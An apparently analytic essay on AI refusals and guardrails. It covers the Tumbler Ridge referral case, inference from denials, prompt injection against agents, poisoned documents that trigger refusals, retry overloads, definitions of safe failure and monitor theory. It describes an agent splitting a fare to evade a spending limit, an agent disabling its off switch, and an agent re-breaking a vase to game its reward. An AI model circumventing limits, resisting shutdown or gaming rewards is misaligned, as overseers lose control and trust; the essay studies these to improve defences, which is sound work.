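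People may not realise that a partial answer is withholding something. One of Tang's interviewees preferred hard refusals because she could recognise them. She described softer ones as "camouflage", boilerplate hidden in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. In the pharmacy example, a patient who receives only general advice may think that is all the chatbot could offer and not phone a pharmacist. The reward for clear explanations should discourage this, but only if the model discloses that it is withholding something.

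Developers have since moved in the same direction, though not all of them want to replace refusals. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals across their 16 models included substantive help of another kind. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### The Tumbler Ridge ban

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The attack injured about 25 other people.

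OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier, after its misuse-detection systems flagged it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, the company considered telling the police but found no credible or imminent planning and decided the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI also cited respect for the user's privacy. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but did not require the company to share data with authorities to protect the public.

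The shooter also had a second account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered this account only after the police released her name, and then shared it with them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her first account, decided not to refer it to the police, and missed the second.

The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended a referral, that leaders overruled it to protect the company's reputation, and that the chatbot helped to plan the attack. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported a debate among about a dozen employees, some of whom wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejects the accusation that the people who make these decisions don't prioritise safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass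 shooting* (2026).

After the attack, OpenAI promised the Canadian government better detection of banned users who return, stronger procedures for contacting the police and a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement. In April, WTOP News reported that the company had also improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress and how staff assess threats. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police. However, the promise to the government still applied to conversations that pose an "imminent and credible risk", which is close to the threshold the account had not met. It is unclear whether OpenAI would refer the same conversations to the police today.

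Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in California in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more in September. In Narcity's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier blames OpenAI for the new cases because it left mediation. The province also sued on 21 September, seeking changes to ChatGPT and compensation that includes the cost of a new school.

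OpenAI wants the victims' cases moved to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December, a U.S. federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with limited redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

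The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) are still investigating the shooting. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is examining how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could have influenced behaviour. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to contest the commissioner's demand for documents.

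Nobody knows what a referral would have changed, because the police might or might not have found grounds to act in June 2025. The province asserts in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the deaths, as Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports. The attack also doesn't show that the ban made matters worse, since the shooter might have done the same with her first account still open. But the ban could protect other people only if it changed what she did, and she got the same service through a second account. OpenAI recorded a successful block in June 2025, and nobody outside the company was then responsible for finding out whether she was dangerous.

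### What a lower referral threshold would cost

A company that refers more people to the police will catch more real threats, but it will also report many people who would never have hurt anyone. In an invented example, a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will carry out an attack. Its reviewers refer eight of those ten to the police, along with 1% of the others. The police receive about 1,008 referrals, and about 1,000 of them concern people who would not have carried out an attack.

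A visit from armed officers can harm someone who wrote violent fiction or was in distress. Tang and colleagues cite media reports of police responses that went badly after families asked for help with a mental health crisis. Fear of being reported can also change what people disclose. One clinician described clients who resolved to tell her nothing more after she had to act on a suicide risk. If people react to chatbots in the same way, a lower threshold for reporting would hide some dangerous conversations.

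On the other hand, making 126 referrals for each real attacker may well be justified if the police can stop a mass killing. That depends on what a referral involves. Clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, asking about plans, intent and access to means, and respond more strongly as the answers become more worrying. A company could similarly have a trained person contact the user before anyone calls the police, though this would waste time if the user has already named a specific target and date.

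Chatbots can also reduce mistakes by asking users what they mean before refusing, as several of Tang's participants wanted. According to Tom's Hardware, British Columbia's complaint objects to the opposite mistake, saying that OpenAI's published guidelines told the model to assume good intentions without asking the user to clarify. A question won't expose a determined liar, but it could have distinguished the man with the single drink from someone who wanted medical advice.

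### Passing a case to a person

All these proposals rely on a human making a better judgement than the software. Researchers study this under the name selective prediction, in which an AI system answers when it is confident and otherwise defers to a person. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

Team accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × h

Suppose an AI system defers 20% of cases to a person and is right on 97% of the rest. If the person is right on 85% of the deferred cases, the team's accuracy is 94.6%. If the person is right on only 75%, it falls to 92.6%. A designer who measures people's accuracy when they work alone may misjudge their accuracy on deferred cases, because those cases are usually harder and the handover message can change how people judge them.

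In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi and colleagues asked participants to judge wildlife camera photographs that an AI system had deferred. The researchers varied whether participants were told about the deferral and whether they saw the system's prediction. Participants were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. A likely reason is that the system defers when its prediction is unreliable, so seeing the prediction may draw people towards a wrong answer.

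The result suggests that a chatbot handing a distressed user to a counsellor should pass on the conversation without its own verdict, such as "low risk". But the result may not apply here, because it comes from photographs of animals, where researchers can check the correct answer. A reviewer who decides against a referral may never learn whether the decision was right. A counsellor may also have only a few minutes to read hundreds of messages, and a summary or warning could save them time they need.

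In the Tumbler Ridge case, too, software passed the account to people. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's automated system had labelled it "gun violence activity and attack planning" before the safety team reviewed it. Researchers could give trained reviewers the same conversations with and without such a label and compare their decisions with those of experienced threat assessors. This would show whether the label changes reviewers' decisions, but not which users would have gone on to hurt someone.

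## What attackers can learn from blocks, and how they can trigger them

A denial can expose the very fact that it should protect. Suppose a company's database holds the bonuses of three employees, a, b and c, in thousands of euros. It has already disclosed that the largest of the three is 9. Someone now asks for the largest of a and b, and the database will answer unless the answer would expose c. There are two cases:

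- If a or b is 9, the true answer is 9. The asker learns nothing new about c, which could be anything up to 9, so the database answers.
- If a and b are both below 9, the true answer is below 9 too. Somebody's bonus is 9, so it must be c's, and the database denies the request.

The database therefore denies the request exactly when c alone is 9. Anyone who knows the rule can work out c from the denial, even though the true answer, say 6, stays secret.

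### Simulatable auditing

Attackers can also combine a denial with a later answer to infer protected values. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, gives an example with three values between 0 and 100, where the database denies any request that would pin a value down to within about one unit. It denies the sum of the first two values, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reveals that the second and third add up to 50. The second value can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The database gave the second answer without taking the earlier denial into account.

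*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a remedy in which the software that decides whether to answer may use the new question and the earlier questions and answers, but not the data behind them. The asker knows these questions and answers too, and could run the same procedure to predict a denial, so the denial reveals nothing new.

In the bonus example, such software checks whether any set of bonuses that fits the known maximum would make an answer unsafe. Bonuses of 3, 5 and 9 would, so it denies the request whatever the real bonuses are. If there are no ties and each employee is equally likely to have the largest bonus, the original rule denies the third of such requests in which c is largest, and each denial reveals c. The simulatable rule denies every such request, and two thirds of its denials withhold a harmless answer.

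Designers have tried to reduce this drawback. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a method for working out what each denial reveals and accounting for it in later decisions. Designers can also add random noise to the answers, which makes them less accurate but avoids many denials.

### The parallel with Spectre

Computer processors can leak information from cancelled work in a similar way. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and runs the next instructions before the check finishes, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results of those instructions, but data they loaded may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. In 2018 researchers published a family of attacks, called Spectre, that exploit this. Which data the instructions loaded can depend on a secret, so an attacker can measure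 which data now loads quickly and work out the secret, even though the processor discarded the value itself. Software can insert a barrier that makes the processor wait for the check, but this slows the program.

### What an agent can pass on after a denial

An attacker can often reach an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent obeys the instructions, it may try to read private data, and a guardrail may deny the attempt.

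*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how a blocked action can still leak information. An agent tries to read a protected file and receives the message "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so it learns that the file exists. It then emails this fact to the attacker. Software that tracks copied data doesn't detect the leak, because none of the file's data was sent. In a pharmacy, a denial such as "record restricted: controlled drug" could similarly reveal a patient's treatment.

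Chinaei's defence blocks the next tool call after a denial, because the denial may have influenced it. The defence stopped a scripted version of this attack, which a simpler tracker missed. But Chinaei acknowledges that it can block harmless calls, because software outside the model can't tell why the agent made them. For example, it could stop a travel-booking agent from buying a permitted €480 ticket after a guardrail had denied one for €520. Read literally, the published algorithm also counts that second block as a new denial and blocks the next call too, so a single denial could stop all further work.

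A model's refusals can also leak information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* reports that two of three models refused some requests more often when the text contained part of a secret they were protecting.

 The third model tested in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) showed no such difference, so the leak is avoidable.

How much a denial reveals depends on what the attacker can observe. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) adapts a security test from research on speculative execution. The test compares an agent with an otherwise identical one that never obeys planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if the user's task could have caused every leak even without planted instructions. Computer-checked proofs show which protections pass.

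One protection that passes the test removes every tool a planted instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof assumes, among other things, that the attacker can't see denials. If an error message or a log reveals them, the agent has to meet a stricter test. Dongol also points out that a guardrail denying every call would pass, so somebody has to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

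Timing can reveal even a silent denial. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact wording of a reply, and planted text makes the agent try to send private data first. If the data differ from the approved reply, the guardrail denies the attempt and the reply goes out at its normal time. If they are identical, the guardrail allows the attempt and the same message arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the message learns whether the private data match the approved reply.

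### Whether to explain a denial

One response to these leaks is to tell the agent less. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system in which a model plans the tool calls and separate software checks each one before it runs. The tool must be on an approved list, the action's impact must be within the limit for the task, and an outside authority must allow it. If the software blocks a call, the model receives only the generic error it would get if the tool had broken. Guerin and Guerin argue that explaining the denial would let the model rephrase its commands and learn where the policy boundary lies.

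The tests covered the system's speed and its answers, but not whether hiding the reasons stops an attacker. A generic error still reveals that the call failed, so an attacker can work out a hidden limit through repeated attempts. Suppose the attacker wants to find a spending limit between €1 and €1,000, set in whole euros, and can cancel any payment that goes through. A denial that quotes the limit reveals it at once. If denials give no reason, the attacker needs about ten attempts, because each one can halve the remaining range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

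The generic error also affects legitimate tasks. When a step fails, KAIJU tries different inputs or another tool. It can't distinguish a denial from a breakdown, so it does the same after a denial, and it can't ask the user for permission. The software checks each new attempt, but the design still causes some of the probing it should prevent.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its guardrail sends the agent a message with the rule it broke, the reason, and what it may still do for the user, and the agent then gets one chance to revise the call. In tests with planted instructions, agents completed 67% of users' tasks with this feedback and 13% when the guardrail only blocked the call. The guardrail doesn't check the revised call, but few attacks succeeded.

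That comparison probably overstates the value of the explanation, because the version that only blocked also did not let the agent try again. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, where agents could continue whether or not they received an explanation, explanations reduced repeated calls but had little clear effect on completed tasks.

A denial can be explained without revealing secrets if the explanation follows the principle of simulatable auditing and uses only what the recipient already knows or may safely learn. A travel-booking agent can be told about a €500 limit if the guardrail adds up all the payments for a trip, because the agent then can't get round the limit by splitting the fare. If the guardrail checks each payment separately, the same explanation shows the agent how to get round it. A message that quotes a patient's record is unsafe however the guardrail works. The full reason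 can go to the user or into a log that the agent can't read.

Researchers could test this directly by running the same guardrail with and without explanations, on ordinary tasks and against an attacker who changes tactics after each denial. They would then count the completed tasks and the harmful actions that got through.

### CaMeL and the information in errors

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, protects agents by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted content, such as emails, but can't call tools. CaMeL tags each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the tags before every tool call. According to Guerin and Guerin, it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, with provable guarantees.

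The tags follow data, but an error can reveal information even when it contains no data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that fails only when a secret meets some condition. Anyone who can see whether it failed learns one yes-or-no fact about the secret per run. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 20 runs with well-chosen conditions would be enough to identify it. The recommended remedy is to return successes and errors in the same form, and to make both take the same steps and the same time. This slows the program, since every run must take as long as the slowest one.

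CaMeL also has a strict mode, in which data inherit the tags of any condition that determined whether the program produced them. This mode catches more indirect leaks but causes more denials. An observer can still learn something from a halt, because a program that halts produces no further data to tag.

Later work has strengthened other parts of the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a mathematical model of agents like CaMeL, with a proof that protected inputs can't influence what an observer sees. The proof is "termination-insensitive", so it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. When each agent had its own CaMeL, a few attacks succeeded because untrusted text from one agent ended up in the instructions to the next. The extended version keeps instructions and data apart between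 agents, and no attack on it succeeded. Both versions failed some harmless tasks because they must fix the program in advance and can't adapt it to what they read. The extended version also failed some because it limits communication between agents.

### Blocks that attackers trigger on purpose

Some attackers want to make a system block legitimate requests. In 2024, Shafran and colleagues showed that planting a single document among those a chatbot searches before answering could make it decline a chosen question. A company with a faulty product could use this to stop a chatbot from answering questions about the product. The same year, Zhang and colleagues found short, harmless-looking texts that made safety filters reject most of the requests containing them.

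Ying and colleagues' 2026 tests show how much a protection against hijacking can help this kind of attacker. The figures below are for an agent using GPT-4o, an older model, on AgentDojo tasks, with planted text written in the most effective of the seven styles they tried.

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed with planted text | Planted instruction carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
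| None | 85% | 58% | 45% |
| DeBERTa detector | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| MELON detector | 83% | 35% | 1% |
| AgentVisor | 85% | 64% | 1% |

Both detectors end the task when they find an attack. MELON stopped almost every planted instruction, but the planted text still cut the share of completed tasks from 83% to 35%. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would have done better against MELON than against an agent with no protection. These texts were written to take control of the agent, so text designed to trigger a detector would presumably cause more blocks. A log that counts each block as a prevented attack would make the detector appear more effective as attackers caused more disruption.

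The attacker may also be able to choose when the block happens. If the travel agent reads the planted text after cancelling the Tuesday flight, the block leaves the traveller without a ticket. If the text stays in the agent's context or memory, it can trigger further blocks.

A planted instruction can also exploit a user's approval. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval lets the agent send any one message. The planted instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the guardrail denies the user's reply. Limiting the approval to the reply's exact wording prevents the attacker from receiving the private data, but the small timing leak described earlier remains.

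AgentVisor's results suggest two defences. The first is to remove the planted part and continue the user's task instead of ending it. The second is to keep untrusted text away from the guardrail, which in AgentVisor sees only the user's request, the developer's instructions and a cleaned record of earlier steps. When Ying and colleagues tested planted text aimed at the guardrail itself, agents completed 87% of their tasks with this separation and 54% without it, because the unprotected guardrail blocked much of the users' own work. Ordering the steps so that little is half finished at any moment also limits the damage from a block, whoever causes it.

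### Retries that keep a service down

Blocks can overload a service even without an attacker, because software often resends rejected requests. Suppose a company's guardrail can check 1,000 actions a second, and its agents propose 800 new ones a second. The guardrail is fail-closed, so if an agent gets no verdict within five seconds, its software treats the action as denied and resends it up to twice.

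Now a fault stops the guardrail for one minute. The agents send every action three times, and by the end of the minute about 132,000 checks are waiting. When the guardrail starts working again, it takes them in order, but the agents have already stopped waiting for them. New actions also wait too long, so the agents send those three times too. That makes 2,400 checks a second, and the guardrail can handle only 1,000. The queue keeps growing and every action is denied, even though the fault is over and the guardrail could handle the normal load.

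Engineers call this a metastable failure. Amazon described one in its DynamoDB database service in September 2015. After a brief network problem, storage servers kept repeating requests to an internal service that was too busy to answer in time. The load was so high that engineers couldn't add capacity until they paused the requests.

Several measures can prevent such a failure or end it:

- The guardrail can discard checks that the agents have already given up on, so that it spends its time on verdicts that still matter.
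- The company can limit retries to 10% of new actions. The total load is then at most 880 checks a second, which the guardrail can handle.
- Agents can wait longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation so that they don't all return at once.
- Operators can hold back new work until the queue has cleared. In the example, they would have to admit fewer than 333 new actions a second, since each one arrives three times.

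The robotaxis in San Francisco put less pressure on their queue in one respect, because a car waiting for an answer sent no new requests. Agents that retry, by contrast, make their own queue longer. An attacker who knows this needs to cause only a short disturbance, because the retries will then add to the backlog.

Generic errors make the problem worse, because an agent that can't tell whether an action was forbidden or the guardrail was busy has reason to retry in both cases. Separate messages for "not allowed" and "try again in a minute" would prevent many of these retries and reveal very little about the policy.

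## Candidate definitions of safe failure, tested on the same cases

A company that wants to report how often its AI system fails safely needs one definition that covers payments, cars, databases and people, and at least five definitions are plausible.

| Definition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No execution | The blocked action did not run | a ∉ X |
| No change | The state is the same as when the task began | S(end) = S(start) |
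| No worse | Expected harm is no greater than under a stated baseline | E[harm after block] ≤ E[harm under baseline] |
| Recoverable | From the state that the block leaves, some available policy would keep the system within a safe set for a stated period | For some π, S(t) ∈ K until time T |
| Bounded loss | Expected harm plus lost benefit stays under a bound | E[harm + lost benefit] ≤ B |

Here a is the blocked action, X is the list of actions that ran, S is the state of the system, and K is the set of acceptable states. E[ ] is a probability-weighted average. The policy π can cover people's actions as well as an agent's. The Recoverable definition is close to the IEC's idea of a safe state that lasts only while something maintains it.

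### Where each definition goes wrong

Five cases from earlier sections can serve as a test:

- **Interrupted trip:** an agent cancels a Tuesday flight, a guardrail denies the €520 replacement, and nobody acts.
- **Halted car:** a driverless car with working sensors loses its connection and stops in the fast lane just past a bend, 80 minutes from help.
- **Revealing denial:** a database declines to give the larger of two bonuses, and the denial exposes a third.
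- **Refused person:** a chatbot refuses a dangerous request from somebody in distress, who sends nothing more.
- **Another route:** after the denial, the agent splits the €520 fare into two payments under the limit, and both go through.

Four of these are clearly not safe failures. Nobody can judge the refused person's case without knowing what happened next, so the right verdict is "unknown". The table uses "the action goes ahead" as the baseline and €100 as the bound.

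| Case | Right verdict | No execution | No change | No worse | Recoverable | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted trip | Not safe | Safe (wrong) | Not safe | Not safe | Safe (wrong) | Not safe |
| Halted car | Not safe | Safe (wrong) | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| Revealing denial | Not safe | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) | Not safe | Depends on the value of the secret |
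| Refused person | Unknown | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) | Unknown | Safe (wrong) | Unknown |
| Another route | Not safe | Safe (wrong) | Not safe | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) |

All five cases pass the "no execution" definition, because the blocked action did not run. The definition works only where the harm lies in the action itself, as with non-consensual intimate images.

The "no change" definition classifies three cases correctly, but it would wrongly count an agent that bought a permitted €480 ticket, or a car that drove itself to the depot, as failing unsafely. It also misses the denial that reveals information, because the database's records stay the same. Including people's knowledge and feelings in the state would fix that, but then almost every refusal would count as a change.

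A system can fail to recognise even a visible effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars were avoiding obstacles, as their designers intended, but lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. The developers later added that knowledge.

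Under the "no worse" definition, the revealing denial passes because the true answer would have exposed the third bonus too. The split fare passes because it costs the employer the same €520 as the denied payment would have. Both would fail against a stricter baseline, such as a database whose denials reveal nothing or an agent that accepts the limit.

The "recoverable" definition passes cases that somebody could put right, even if nobody does. The traveller could rebook, the agent could have asked the employer, and the distressed person could phone a crisis line. A stricter version would require a recovery policy that a named person or system will actually follow. The trip and the split fare would then fail, and the result for the distressed person would be unknown. Even the stricter version leaves out harm already done, so a car that injures a pedestrian and then parks safely would pass.

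"Bounded loss" counts the most effects, but it requires a monetary value for the effects on the refused person, which nobody has measured. The split fare passes because it exceeds the employer's limit by only €20. The definition also allows rare disasters because it limits only the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €50 million has an expected cost of €50, which is within the bound.

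### The choice of baseline

AI researchers ran into the problem of baselines while trying to train agents that do a task without needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

Total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight given to that deviation. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but walk around a vase in its way. The paper compares three baselines in small simulated worlds.

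The first candidate defines safe failure by comparison with the starting state. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent gets a penalty even though the customer did the eating. Agents trained with this penalty learned to take the dish off the belt.

Another candidate compares the outcome with the world in which the agent never acted. In one case, a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks after all.

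The remaining candidate, "stepwise inaction", compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removes both incentives but can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the time of the comparison. By the time it breaks, the next baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the agent doing nothing for many more steps, once from the state after the action and once from the baseline.

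Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, show how large this error can be. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change its ability to achieve them:

Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could still collect for extra goal i, s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ is doing nothing. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, and the agent can disable its off switch on either of the next two steps. With a typical discount on future rewards (0.996 per step), disabling the switch on the first step is worth 250. Doing nothing on that step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the second. The penalty is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being off. In the experiments, the simplest version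 of the agent disabled the switch.

The three baselines also lead to different verdicts on the interrupted trip. The right-hand column adds an airline strike that would have grounded the Tuesday flight anyway.

| Baseline | Ordinary day | Day with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Not safe: the traveller had a flight and now has none | Not safe, for the same reason |
| Never having acted | Not safe: the traveller would still have the flight | €60 worse: no flight either way, but the airline would have refunded the full fare |
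| Doing nothing from the denied payment on | Safe: the outcome is identical | Safe: the outcome is identical |

Using the starting state as the baseline makes the agent's operator answerable for a strike. Stepwise inaction is the best of the three baselines for training agents, but it cannot be used to judge blocks. A blocked agent does nothing at that step, which is the same as the baseline, so every block passes. Stepwise inaction is still useful because it penalises the earlier cancellation, the step that needed a check, as long as the simulation runs ahead to Tuesday.

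"Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for anything already in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash at any moment if the driving system did nothing. Since a crash would also spill any coffee in the car, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Stopping in the fast lane would also always look good compared with a crash. Following the road would be a better default, but the researchers acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

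The measure of deviation matters as well. If d only records whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

N is the number of states, and R measures how easily the agent can reach state s from the baseline or from the current state. An exact calculation requires computing R for every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny environments.

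Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random extra goals were enough to prevent damage in their experiments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to choose the baseline action.

### What a monitor can enforce

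Suppose a company uses a guardrail to enforce the rule "every cancellation is followed by a rebooking." Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows why this fails if the guardrail can only watch a program's steps and halt it.

After a cancellation, the monitor cannot determine whether a rebooking will follow. If the program stops there, the run consists of a cancellation alone and breaks the rule. To prevent this, the monitor would have to halt the program before every cancellation, including those that a rebooking would have followed. A monitor of this kind can therefore enforce a rule only if every beginning of a permitted run is itself permitted, which means the rule must allow the program to stop at any point.

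Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", meaning that nothing bad ever happens. The name is misleading here, because a program that halts immediately satisfies every such rule except one that forbids everything. Schneider gives the example of a business that must serve each customer who has paid. A monitor can prevent the business's software from doing anything else after the payment, but the software can still stop, leaving the business with the money and the customer unserved.

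The company could enforce a stricter rule, "never cancel before the replacement is booked". A run can stop at any point without breaking this rule. But as Schneider notes, a stricter rule may exclude acceptable runs, such as one where the airline won't issue the new ticket until the passenger has given up the old one.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by halting a program. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts. Halting can enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Decay heat and a patient's need for medicine both continue in real time after the program halts.

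More powerful monitors can do better. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Applied to the trip, such a monitor would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the cancellation. The monitor holds it back but lets the agent continue as if it had gone through.
2. The agent proposes the new booking. If the price is within the limit, the monitor releases both actions in order.
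3. If the price is too high, the monitor discards both, and the traveller keeps the Tuesday flight.

This is essentially a database transaction. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) prove that edit automata can enforce "renewal" properties, provided that doing nothing is allowed. Under such a property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far is acceptable. Renewal properties include all safety properties, as well as rules about completing transactions.

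The method can fail when tasks overlap. If an agent serves many travellers, there may always be someone between flights, so a monitor that must preserve the order of actions could delay those actions forever. Handling each traveller separately would avoid this.

A monitor also can't pretend that an action has happened if something outside has to respond to it. It can't hold back an email and still show the agent the reply, or invent an airline's refund amount that the agent needs to choose a new flight. It also can't insert an action that requires a password it doesn't have.

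*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to guardrails for AI agents. Ray proves that a guardrail cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" if it must decide before each irreversible action and leave compliant runs unaltered. Letting the guardrail substitute a different action does not make such rules enforceable. The proof treats a block as an action with no outside effect, and Ray states that this leaves out the block's delay, its visibility, and its effects on memory and retries. The proof therefore does not cover a leaked secret or a workaround.

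Schneider excluded monitors that use information about what a program might do next, and left open how much that information would add. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses such information. The agent first writes a plan as a flow chart. A proof tool then checks that every tool call meets its conditions, that no path leads to a dead end, and that every path obeys the rules, including rules about actions that must come later. During the task, a monitor checks each call. If it blocks one, the agent can look for another permitted step in the plan.

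On 207 tasks with four models, none of the system's runs broke a formal rule, while the best competing method followed the rules in at most 93% of runs. The system's success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best competitor. This is good evidence that checking the whole plan reduces the conflict between blocking actions and finishing tasks, at least where people have checked the formal rules by hand. However, if the system cannot verify the whole plan in time, it goes ahead with a partly verified one. It also aborts a run when a tool returns a result that breaks the tool's specification, which can leave a task half finished.

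### When blocking is worthwhile

Suppose that a proposed action is harmful with probability p and would then do harm H. Blocking a harmless action costs c. Blocking a harmful one still leaves residual harm r, for example because the agent or the person finds another way. The expected losses are:

Allow: p × H

Block: (1 − p) × c + p × r

Blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)c + pr. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(H + c − r) > c, so the guardrail should block when:

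p > c / (H + c − r)

This holds as long as r is smaller than H. The table shows the threshold for H = 100. A false block has a loss of 1 if it comes before the task starts, and 20 if it leaves the task half finished.

| Residual harm r | Threshold with c = 1 | Threshold with c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 60 | 2.4% | 33.3% |
| 90 | 9.1% | 66.7% |
| 100 | Never block | Never block |

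A residual harm of 60 could mean that 60% of blocked attempts cause the full harm by another route. A designer who assumes r = 0 would start blocking at 1%, but allowing the action does less harm on average between 1% and 2.4%. The timing of the block matters even more. It may be right to block the same payment at 5% before the agent has cancelled anything but not afterwards, which is another reason to check early.

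The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The guardrail's estimate of p is accurate.
- All losses are on one scale, and it doesn't matter who bears them or whether they come as many small losses or one disaster.
- Allowing a harmless action costs nothing.
- Each decision stands alone, so a block changes neither the next proposal nor the cost of the next block, except through c and r.
- The only choices are to allow and to block.

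Relaxing the last assumption can make escalation the best choice. Suppose a human check adds a loss of e, the human always judges correctly, and blocking an action confirmed as harmful still leaves a loss of r. Escalation then has an expected loss of e + pr. With H = 100, c = 1, r = 60 and e = 0.5, it is the best choice when p is between 1.25% and 50%. The guardrail should allow the action below that range and block it without a check above it. A slow or careless human would narrow the range.

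The most doubtful assumption is that decisions are independent of each other. For a fixed stream of proposals, Ray derives the lowest rate of false blocks that any guardrail with the same information can achieve at a given rate of missed violations. But when blocks influence what the agent proposes next, scores from recorded runs without a guardrail may not show the real trade-off between the two. Ray also notes that a statistical guarantee on missed violations can be empty, because a guardrail that blocks everything satisfies it.

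### How benchmarks score a blocked action

Many tests of agents check only whether the model refused or called a forbidden tool. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, object that an agent may attempt something dangerous that a safeguard then blocks, or make a suspicious call that harms nobody. Their benchmark runs 496 tasks with working tools and records changes to files, processes and network connections. An AI model then gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for preventing the harmful outcome, recognising the risk and completing the legitimate task.

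In tasks with a planted instruction, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An agent that obeys the instruction, runs into a safeguard and never finishes the user's work could therefore score 0.6. One that spots the trap but abandons the work could score 0.8. In another group of tasks, where the danger comes from a vague request rather than an attacker, only the outcome counts, so an agent that did nothing could get full marks.

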